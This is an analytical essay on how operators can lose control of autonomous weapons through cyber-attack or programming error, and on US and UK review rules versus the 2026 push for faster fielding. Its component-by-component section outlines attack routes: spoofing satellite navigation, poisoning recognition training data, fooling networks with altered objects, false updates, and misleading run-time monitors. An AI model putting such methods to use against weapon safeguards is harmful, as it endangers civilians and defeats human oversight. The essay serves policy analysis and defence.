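# Keeping control of autonomous weapons against cyber-attack and programming error

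## What it means to lose control of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Whoever launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Control over such a weapon therefore consists of what its operators decided before launch and any means they keep of redirecting or stopping it afterwards. They have lost control when they no longer determine what it attacks or whether it stops. This can happen because an intruder has broken into its computers, because a programmer or soldier has made a mistake, or because no order can reach the weapon.

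### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), as issued in 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update to the directive. Under the 2023 definitions, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons differ in who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may track the target, time the shot and home in by itself. A specific group is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of tanks or one flight of aircraft, rather than every tank of a given model. A missile sent to find any tank of that model is therefore autonomous, while the same missile is semi-autonomous if it is sent after one column that an operator has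 picked out on video.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon with an override. It can attack without anyone's approval, but its operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. That last condition is hard to meet because the fault may be in the equipment that carries the override. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out a common shorthand in which the human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. The primer treats supervised weapons as separate from autonomous ones, whereas the directive counts them as a subclass, so people can agree on all the facts about a weapon and still disagree on whether to call it autonomous.

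States had no common definition until September 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, agreed on a non-binding text, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The text covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without their operator intervening. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks stated for the record that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or primary function. Much as the directive does, the chair also distinguished a formation that the planners have selected themselves from a class of objects within which the weapon chooses its target.

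Both definitions have a gap that matters for anyone interested in failures. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a philosophical comparison of the definitions on offer, object to the word "can" in the US version. Read strictly, it excludes a weapon that is temporarily broken, so a rule about autonomous weapons would cease to cover one just when it malfunctions. They would add the words "if properly functioning". The UN wording seems open to the same objection, and the repair costs nothing. Their other complaint is that the US definition is too broad, since it takes in missile-defence systems and even landmines that have existed for decades. (The directive deals with mines by excluding them from its scope.)

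### The parts of a searching drone

For example, a drone carrying two small guided bombs flies to a search area ten kilometres square, looks for armoured vehicles for up to an hour, bombs one if its software recognises one, and flies home. An operator at a ground station watches the video and can cancel an attack or call the drone back. The drone is autonomous and operator-supervised as long as the radio works. If the radio drops out, the drone is still autonomous but no longer supervised. With nearly the same hardware, it could be semi-autonomous, attacking only a vehicle that the operator had marked on the screen.

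Each part of an autonomous weapon system can go wrong through a programming error, which is a fault in the code, or a deployment error, which is a fault in how people configure, update or use a system that is itself sound. An adversary can also interfere with each part, sometimes without entering any computer.

**Navigation.** The drone works out its position from satellite signals and from inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation. The inertial estimate drifts over time. A programming error in converting between two map reference systems could shift every position by some hundreds of metres. A crew that enters the corners of yesterday's search area makes a deployment error with a similar result. An adversary can jam the satellite signals with noise, leaving the drone with only the drifting inertial estimate. An adversary can also spoof the signals by transmitting false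 ones that the receiver accepts as real. The drone then searches the wrong side of a border while every other component works as designed.

**Sensors.** Suppose the drone has an ordinary camera and a thermal one. If faulty code stamps the images with the wrong time, the aim point will lag behind a moving vehicle. If a technician replaces a camera and keeps the old calibration file, the aim will be off by a constant angle. An adversary outside the system can dazzle the camera or place decoys in front of it, and an intruder on the drone's internal network could replace the images.

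**Recognition software** is typically a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on labelled examples. The term "programming error" fits it badly, because nobody wrote the rule that fails. The fault is more likely to lie in the training images. If they include too few tractors in snow, for example, the network may label a snow-covered tractor as a tank. Sending a network trained on desert images into a northern winter is a deployment error, and so is lowering the confidence threshold for one mission and forgetting to restore it. An intruder might corrupt the training data through a supplier months before launch. Someone with no access to any computer might alter an object's appearance so that the network mislabels it.

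The **decision logic** is conventional code that takes the label and applies the mission's rules, checking whether the object is inside the search area, whether the time window is still open and whether the location is on a list of protected sites. A programming error could make the code treat a list that fails to load as an empty one. A deployment error could be loading last month's list. An intruder who edits the list or the boundaries of the area changes what the drone attacks without changing how it flies, so the operator may notice nothing. Designers can add a run-time monitor, a simple and separately checked program that watches the complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a set limit. A monitor could block any release outside the search area, but if it takes its position from the same satellite receiver as the rest of the drone, spoofing misleads it too.

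The last link is the weapon-release circuit, which has its own software and arms and drops the bomb. A programming error might leave a release command active after a cancel order has arrived. A crew might fly a training sortie with the system in live mode. An intruder who reached this circuit could release a bomb without having to spoof the camera or the network, or could block every release and leave the owner with an aircraft unable to release its weapons.

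**Radio link.** The link carries video to the crew and orders to the drone. Badly written code might queue an order to cancel an attack behind routine traffic, and a crew might load the wrong encryption key. An adversary can jam the link or, if the drone does not check where its orders come from, send its own. When contact ends, the drone falls back on lost-link behaviour that its designers chose in advance: return, circle, land or carry on. This choice rarely matters for most present-day drones. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as dependent on a continuous operator link for flying, navigating, identifying targets and firing, and most of them crash or drift away when they lose it. An autonomous drone can keep operating without the link, so it can also carry out an attack after the crew has lost the ability to cancel it.

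**Ground station.** Here the drone is only as secure as some fairly ordinary computers and the people who use them. A programming error could make a display show frozen video as live. A deployment error could leave an operator believing that the drone will ask before attacking when someone has set it not to. An intruder here gains the operator's authority, and the drone cannot distinguish the intruder's orders from genuine ones because they carry the right credentials. The station may matter even more in future, because an error in software that assigns targets to many drones at once would affect all of them. CSIS argue that such software itself meets the directive's test for an autonomous weapon, because it selects and engages the targets.

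**Update system.** Drones need new software, maps, keys and recognition networks. An update can introduce a programming error, and if a hurried unit installs it on only half the fleet, the two halves may be incompatible. An intruder who gets a false update accepted can change any other part of every drone that receives it. Engineers call it common-mode failure when many units fail at once because they share a fault, a key or an update.

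### Four outcomes

These causes lead to four outcomes, which discussions of "losing control" often run together.

Takeover means that an unauthorised party gains control and directs the weapon or decides where it goes. The intruder need not be able to fire it. Spoofing that leads a drone to land in enemy territory is a takeover even if the drone drops no bombs.

In an unintended engagement, a weapon uses force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense's definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This can happen while the radio is working and the operator is watching, if the weapon fires too soon after recognising a target for anyone to react. A mislabelled tractor, an outdated list or a spoofed position can each cause an unintended engagement,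 and the wreckage may not show which was responsible.

A weapon that cannot be recalled may still be following its crew's instructions exactly. This becomes a problem when circumstances change after launch, such as when a ceasefire takes effect or a column of refugees enters the search area. Jamming or a bug in the cancel order can prevent recall, but the weapon may also have been deliberately designed that way. A drone that carries no receiver after launch cannot take orders from an intruder or its owner.

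Finally, the weapon may become unusable. A corrupted update may ground the fleet, or the commander may ground it on suspicion of tampering. This outcome gets less attention, probably because no bystander is hurt, but an army that loses its drones in the middle of a battle has suffered a serious defeat. Preventing one of these outcomes can also make another more likely. A drone that flies home whenever it loses contact is less likely to attack after its operators have changed their minds, but an enemy with a jammer can send it home at will.

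### Accident and attack

The directive groups nearly all these causes under "failure", which its glossary defines as any real or apparent loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. The possible causes it lists include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors, degraded communications, cyber-attack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unforeseen situations. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists shows that the 2012 version had much the same list. Minimising failure here means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job.

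Grouping cyber-attack and programming error together as loss of control makes sense to a commander, who cares about the outcome and may not learn the cause for weeks, if ever. But the two risks need different evidence, because how often a fault occurs by accident doesn't show how often an enemy could trigger it. Suppose a drone's recognition network mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle whenever the bus carries a certain kind of load on its roof, and one bus in 10,000 does. Test flights over ordinary traffic would show an error rate of one in 10,000 buses. An enemy who discovers the weakness and wants the drone's owner blamed for a massacre can load a bus that way on purpose, and the network will mistake that bus for an armoured vehicle every time.

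Let p(x) be how often situation x arises and e(x) the chance that the drone errs in it. The accident rate is the sum of p(x)e(x) over all situations, so rare situations contribute little to it. The risk from an attacker depends instead on the largest e(x) among the situations the attacker can bring about, however rarely they would otherwise arise.

Redundancy is weakened in the same way. If two sensors fail independently, each on one flight in 1,000, both will fail on one flight in a million. If an adversary can disturb both at once, their failures are no longer independent, and there is no reason to believe the one-in-a-million figure.

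So different methods apply to accidents and attacks. Verification and validation means checking that a system was built to its specification and that the specification fits the real task. Combined with records of many flights in known conditions, it can support an estimate of how often accidents will happen, provided future conditions resemble past ones. For attacks, the nearest equivalent is adversarial testing, in which a team acts as the enemy and tries to make the system fail. If the team finds nothing, that is evidence about what a team with that skill, access and time can find, and it loses value as attackers get better tools. Formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification, holds for every input the specification covers, including those an enemy has chosen carefully. It offers no protection against a stolen password or a specification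 that left something out. The directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", and it refers designers to one standard for system safety and another for cybersecurity.

Still, the two risks are connected. A coding error that would never cause an accident may let an intruder in. An attacker can also make a rare condition common. If the drone loses radio contact on one flight in 500, a fault in its lost-link code could stay hidden for years of peacetime flying, then appear across the whole fleet the first day an enemy switches on a jammer.

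## The case that testing and review can make the weapons safe enough

Armed forces already use weapons that can kill the wrong people, such as shells that explode in storage and missiles that stray. They usually manage these risks by setting design rules, running trials and holding a named official accountable for the decision to use the weapon. Many defence officials think autonomous weapons need more of the same measures. They accept that an intruder could take control of an autonomous weapon, or that it could attack the wrong target, but they think careful engineering and accountable approval can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. US Directive 3000.09 reflects this view. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which a group of states endorsed in 2023, contains a looser version of it.

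Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, makes this case in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that weapons with autonomous functions have proved safe and reliable since May 1943, when American forces first used in combat a torpedo that homed in on the sound of submarines. In his view, the accuracy of these weapons has also spared civilians. In the Second World War, half the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany landed more than a kilometre from their targets. People also make the mistakes that critics fear from machines. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those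 errors.

Work also rejects a blanket rule that a person must be able to stop a weapon at every moment. One American bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each picks out a vehicle and attacks it within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators. He warns that if the rules required that, some commanders might go back to unguided weapons, which are less accurate and which nobody can recall either.

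His best evidence of official caution is the Pentagon's rejection of LOCAAS, a munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War. It could fly about 110 kilometres, search some 160 square kilometres for missile launchers and destroy any that matched its library of targets. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never put it into service because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. A data link would have let operators step in, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

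The eighty-year record is weaker evidence about searching drones than it first appears, because Work classifies most of the weapons in it as semi-autonomous, meaning that a person chose the target or group of targets. The autonomous weapons that searched an area have almost no combat record. LOCAAS never entered service, and an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile left service without seeing combat. The rest of the record is mostly air defence systems, such as Patriot and Aegis, whose crews can quickly take back control. Work himself rates the risk of unintended engagements higher for autonomous weapons than for semi-autonomous ones. The case therefore depends largely on whether the review process can handle weapons with little track record.

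### From design to service under the 2023 directive

If the US Army wanted to buy the searching drone described earlier, the Department of Defense's 2023 directive would set requirements for the drone's design, trials and years in service. The White House ordered the department to update the directive in 2026.

The designers start with limits. The drone must complete its engagements within a time, an area and any other constraints that match what its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. With the radio down, it can only break off. The 2012 version of the directive limited only time. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a clause-by-clause commentary, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, concludes that the department can no longer field weapons that are unbounded in time and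 geography. His reading seems right, but the directive sets no maximum. A commander who intended a week-long search of a whole province would formally meet the requirement, and it would be up to the reviewers to object, as the Pentagon's leaders did with LOCAAS.

The designers must also fit safety features, cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make it harder for anyone who captures a drone to study or alter it. How strong these must be depends on the harm that an unintended engagement or interference by unauthorised parties could cause. This is sensible, since a smoke launcher needs less protection than a cruise missile. But the level of protection required differs greatly depending on whether the assessor considers one drone with two bombs or a thousand drones that take their software from the same server.

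Several rules deal with the crew's mistakes. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the drone will, report the drone's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules should prevent deployment errors such as an operator wrongly believing that the drone will request approval before attacking. The directive also calls for technology and data that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. Scharre links this addition to neural networks, which had barely begun to spread in 2012 and are often hard to explain.

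Before formal development begins, the project needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At this stage they are judging a design and plans. They review the limits and protections described above and check whether the design and its intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, whether the test plans are good enough, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

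Engineers then verify and validate the hardware and software, and testers try the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, looking among other things for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Testers have to repeat their cyber-attacks as the system changes, because a clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next. These rules apply to every purchasing route the Army uses, including fast-track programmes. It is difficult to determine how much confidence any feasible number of trials can give.

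The drone needs a second approval before fielding, which means putting it into operational use. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research, and the three officials now require results, whereas earlier they accepted plans. Among other things, the trials must have shown that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. The Army must also have a way to monitor changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail. If a unit trained in the desert takes its drones to a snowy country, somebody should notice that the old test results no longer apply and order new trials.

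The same discipline applies to later software changes. Testers check that an update has not weakened critical safety features, look for new operating states, such as searching, attacking or returning to base, and examine which states can follow which. If an update let the drone go straight from returning to attacking, the Pentagon's director of operational testing could order new trials of the whole system. The Department of Defense's 2012 text prescribed regression testing, which reruns tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The 2023 text allows whatever methods are the best available, a flexibility Scharre welcomes because the technology moves fast. The drone must go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change enough.

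Quick correction conflicts with careful retesting, and the directive requires both without specifying how to balance them. If the drones start attacking tractors in the middle of a war, the Army must either ground them or fly them with the fault while it tests the repair. An untested repair may introduce a worse fault. An intruder would also want to use the quick route for updates.

### Exemptions and the waiver

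Four kinds of weapon need no senior review, though they still have to go through testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again if they target only equipment
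- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

The Army's drone needs senior review because it searches for vehicles to destroy. It would no longer need that review if the Army removed the autonomous mode, so that the drone could attack only targets its operator had marked. An autonomous, lethal weapon that selects people as targets always needs review, but the directive does not forbid it.

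The exemptions for defensive weapons are wider than they were in 2012. As Scharre points out, the old text covered only weapons located with the people they were defending, who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new text also lets an exempt weapon defend a base from elsewhere over a network, or be mounted on an uncrewed ship. For weapons on uncrewed ships, it also drops the restriction to sudden or massed attacks. These changes weaken a safeguard against losing control, because a soldier standing next to a malfunctioning gun can cut its power whatever has happened to its software and radio, while an operator at the far end of a network needs at least some of both to be working.

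The 2023 text also dropped the 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to start choosing their own targets when communications failed. A drone built to do that on purpose would still need senior review, because it has an autonomous mode. But designers no longer have an explicit instruction to prevent it from happening by accident, and must infer one from the general rules on failure.

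In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. Any one of the three under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, may request the waiver. The 2012 text joined its three officials with "and", which suggested that they had to agree. Scharre calls the waiver an escape clause from the whole approval process. It covers only the approvals and the checks attached to them. The duties to test the weapon, secure it, limit its engagements and carry out a legal review are set out elsewhere in the directive, although only the 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. A waiver removes the requirement that someone outside the programme confirm that all this work has been done. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require a review once the emergency is over.

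### What counts as an acceptable level of failure

The 2023 directive's definition of failure states that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Scharre takes this to mean that the department does not expect zero failures.

People who hold this view think the clause is simply honest, since every weapon in service fails sometimes. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, criticised the clause in a 2023 analysis of the directive, arguing that never engaging could be the right outcome for a weapon that operates without meaningful human control or that targets people. Better testing would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether some weapons should be weighed against military benefit at all.

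The directive does not specify how many unintended engagements are acceptable, though it assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without a specified number, two honest review panels could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, offers one way to set the threshold. Where AI replaces or supplements an existing method, developers must consider whether that method's performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new system is at least as good overall. For the drone, this could mean comparing its rate of wrongful attacks with that of pilots on similar missions. The comparison is reasonable for accidents but less so for enemy attacks on the drone, because a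 drone could make half as many mistakes as a pilot in ordinary conditions and still have a weakness that an enemy could trigger in every drone at will.

### The missing words about control

The 2012 directive named two outcomes that a robust design should guard against, an unintended engagement and "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text no longer mentions loss of control. Its clauses on design, testing and monitoring refer instead to unauthorised parties interfering with a weapon's operation.

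Human Rights Watch objected to the removal of "control" from the directive. It values the word because it covers both the judgment to stop a weapon and the physical ability to do so. It also noted that the United States had repeatedly objected to the word in international talks. A Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the department had dropped the word for technical accuracy, since people kept asking what control meant and how it differed from judgment. The directive keeps its central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch points out that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides.

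The new wording is broader in that it covers an intruder who interferes with a weapon without taking it over, for instance by corrupting its map. But it is narrower in that several passages of the 2012 text referred to "loss of control of the system" without mentioning an intruder, which would have covered a weapon that nobody could recall. The 2023 definition also measures success at minimising failure by unintended engagements, so a drone lured into landing at an enemy airfield would not count against that measure. The cybersecurity rules still cover that case, and the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, require an ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. A careful design team would probably build much the same drone under either text, but a reviewer working from the 2023 definitions has less reason to treat loss of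 control as a failure in itself.

The definition of an unintended engagement also changed. In 2012 it was a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that the operators had not meant to target, and in 2023 it became a use of force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new version leaves out indirect harm, such as when a weapon damages civilian infrastructure and people suffer as a result. The Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term to cover anything a weapon targets without being designed to. Both have a point, since a missed shot at a school bus would count only under the new definition, but damage to a power station near the intended target is harder to fit into it, although both versions also count unacceptable collateral damage.

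Scharre and Human Rights Watch agree that one change softened the directive. The 2012 text said testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, while the 2023 text says they provide "sufficient confidence", a phrase Human Rights Watch counted six times. The new wording promises less but is probably more truthful, because no series of trials can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave in a war. However, "sufficient", like "acceptable" and "appropriate", leaves the standard to whoever is judging.

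### The Political Declaration and the British rules

The United States took the same approach abroad with the Political Declaration, which it presented in The Hague in February 2023. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed it by that November. The declaration covers all military uses of AI, from payroll to weapons. Endorsing states should give each system a well-defined use, test its safety and security throughout its life, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence applications, and be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by switching the system off. If a system keeps learning in service, they should monitor it to check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

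In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks justify these measures by arguing that safeguards should become stricter as the consequences of failure become more serious. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration, and Jenks is a legal adviser to the US Army. They cite the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 as an example of proper oversight. They add that the safeguard need not be a person. On a space rocket, an automatic system that detects a fault and destroys the vehicle can react much faster than a controller watching a screen.

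The declaration is not legally binding and sets up no inspections. States promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done. The transparency provision concerns a state's own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks confirm that it gives outsiders no right to audit. An endorsement is therefore evidence of what a government thinks is good practice, but weak evidence of how well it secures its drones.

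The British rules are more detailed. JSP 936 covers nearly all of the ministry's AI and calls for "meaningful human control", a phrase the American directive does not use. The ministry wants to achieve this through human involvement suited to the context. Developers must constrain a system's behaviour, which may mean limiting where it operates, when it operates or what it can do. They must analyse security threats to the supply chain and development environment as well as to the finished system, and tell the person who owns the risk about every known vulnerability that remains. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

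The two countries also use different criteria to decide who must approve a system. The United States goes by the type of weapon, and Britain by the level of risk. British officials rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of harm, and the gravest cases go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. This prevents a dangerous weapon from escaping review because it falls into an exempt category. But the level of approval depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If a team wrongly believes that its drone's encryption is sound, the rating will be too low and the decision may go to a less senior official, who may be less likely to find the mistake.

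JSP 936 describes itself as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in 2024. It warns that AI cannot be guaranteed to work without error, even in the conditions it was designed for. It also acknowledges that with machine learning, engineers often cannot trace a requirement to the piece of software that fulfils it, and such tracing is a large part of how they check conventional code. By 2025 each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer responsible for applying the rules, UK Defence Journal reported. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research laboratory.

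### How much the reviews have been used

Supporters of this approach can point to a detailed process but few public examples of it working. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. When asked in January 2023 whether any had gone through it since, the official at the civil society briefing declined to discuss individual weapons. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said in a Bloomberg story, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. If that is true, few weapons may have needed the review by then.

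A shortage of reviews could mean that the armed services were cautious and proposed few weapons that needed one, or that the exemptions covered most of what they wanted to build. The 2023 directive should make the second possibility easier to check inside the Pentagon, because officials must now document every decision that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon is exempt. People outside have no such record. LOCAAS is still the clearest known case of the department rejecting an autonomous weapon as too risky, and department leaders made that decision before the directive existed.

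## The case for fielding quickly

Reviewing a weapon can take months or years, during which soldiers fight without it. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, thinks this delay has become more dangerous than the faults the reviewers are looking for. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told its staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want. The strategy covers all of the department's AI, from office software to tools for running a battle.

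The first argument for fielding quickly is that enemies adapt quickly. Suppose reviewers take 40 weeks to approve the searching drone, and the enemy changes its jammers every eight weeks. When soldiers launch the drone, they will face jammers five versions newer than those in its first trials. Adding more trials would widen the gap. Hegseth made the same point in September 2026, when he said that the "pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The strategy gives no measured figure for how fast opponents adapt, but politicians of both parties accept that there is a problem. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator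 who has criticised the rush, has said that it is hard to adjust as fast as warfare is changing, according to a Reagan Foundation (2026) summary of a panel.

If the weapon works, delay also leads directly to deaths. Suppose a new defence against drones would save ten soldiers a month. Three more months of trials would mean 30 more deaths, so the trials would be worthwhile only if they prevented faults that would have killed more than 30 people. By this reasoning, the decision not to field LOCAAS may also have led to deaths, though nobody can count them. The Straits Times story attributes about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones, which suggests that an army short of drones, or of defences against them, will lose many people. This is weaker evidence for autonomous weapons, because most drones today depend on an operator's radio link.

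This comparison works reasonably well for accidents, because trials give some idea of how often they happen, but it works badly for attacks. If an enemy can trigger the same fault in every weapon at once, the number of deaths depends on when the enemy chooses to do it, so trials can't provide an estimate.

People who favour speed also expect soldiers to find faults sooner than testers would. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle on one flight in 2,000. A programme of 200 trial flights would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A fleet of 500 drones, each flying once a day, would encounter it every four days on average. The strategy calls for giving AI to operators, getting their feedback "within days not years" and sending out updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

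The drawback of finding faults in use is that each discovery is a real attack on the wrong vehicle. The army learns nothing from it unless somebody notices, so a department that intends to find faults this way has to watch for them. For a report of October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so these figures are only a rough guide.

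Field use is also a poor way to find a weakness that the enemy has found first. An enemy who discovers that a certain load on a bus's roof fools the drone has good reason to hide this until exploiting it will do the most damage. Fielding drones early may even help the enemy find weaknesses, because the enemy can take crashed drones apart.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells all national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It has four "pillars":

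- adoption: agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay
- adaptation: they must adapt commercial or open-source AI, but may build or customise their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product
- assurance: the AI they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they must carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification
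- accountability: commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use and for protecting civil liberties

The assurance pillar is the main reply to people who think the memorandum sacrifices safety for speed. It orders agencies to ensure that no supplier or adversary can disable or secretly alter a system. Other clauses call for standard test methods within 120 days and, if Congress funds it, an AI test range.

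In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz take the memorandum's assurance language seriously. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards rather than trading one for the other. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of updating Directive 3000.09 in 2022, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change. He worries about whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the responsible half of the policy.

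Under the memorandum's definition, a system is controllable if people can watch what it does and what results, and if it can be corrected when necessary. When the searching drone loses its radio link, its crew can neither watch nor correct it, so it is uncontrollable until contact returns, unless an onboard run-time monitor counts as corrective action. The definition doesn't require a person to make the correction, or require the correction to come before the bomb falls.

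Robustness means keeping up "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". This is hard to achieve with a neural network trained only on desert images, and it may be the wrong goal for a weapon. If a drone using that network strays into a snowy region, its owners would probably rather it stopped attacking than kept up its usual rate of attacks. The definition can allow for this if "performance" includes stopping when appropriate, but that isn't explicit.

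An updated Directive 3000.09 could settle such questions. The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue one and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. No update appears to have been made public by early December, so the department may have missed the deadline or withheld the new text. NDTV reported that the department revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. The revised doctrine suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas in relying on AI alone.

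The memorandum gives few details about the update. The new directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it must be consistent with all four pillars. An official could cite the first pillar to justify dropping a senior review as an unnecessary barrier, or the third to justify keeping it as a form of assurance.

### Delay as an operational risk

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones gives a better idea of what faster approval means in practice. It speeds up the routine safety, security and legal checks on equipment ranging from passive sensors to weapons. Much of this equipment is not autonomous. But for many operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, these checks matter more than senior review, because the 2023 directive already exempts these weapons from that review.

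Officials must treat delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Hegseth had described obstacles in testing and evaluation in the same terms in January, as reported by Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A summary by the trade news site ExecutiveGov explains how the new rules work:

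- An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't reply within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office.
- When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, and troops can use the equipment while staff finish the longer-term documents.
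- A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials must use test results and clearances from other services and agencies to speed up their own decisions.
- Lawyers should finish their review of a weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need.

The memo also orders a single process for letting tested systems connect to the department's networks, with the aim of cutting approval from months to days or weeks.

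Much of this is sensible. The Army learns little by repeating the Navy's safety trials on the same gun. An interim approval with an end date is also better than a waiver under Directive 3000.09, which can be open-ended. The department's announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members.

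However, the paperwork requirements favour approval. Only officials who refuse have to write an explanation, which they may then have to defend to superiors. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Commanders are still supposed to weigh the risk of using the equipment. But a reviewer who suspects a security hole may find it hard to justify a refusal in writing without proof, which takes time to find.

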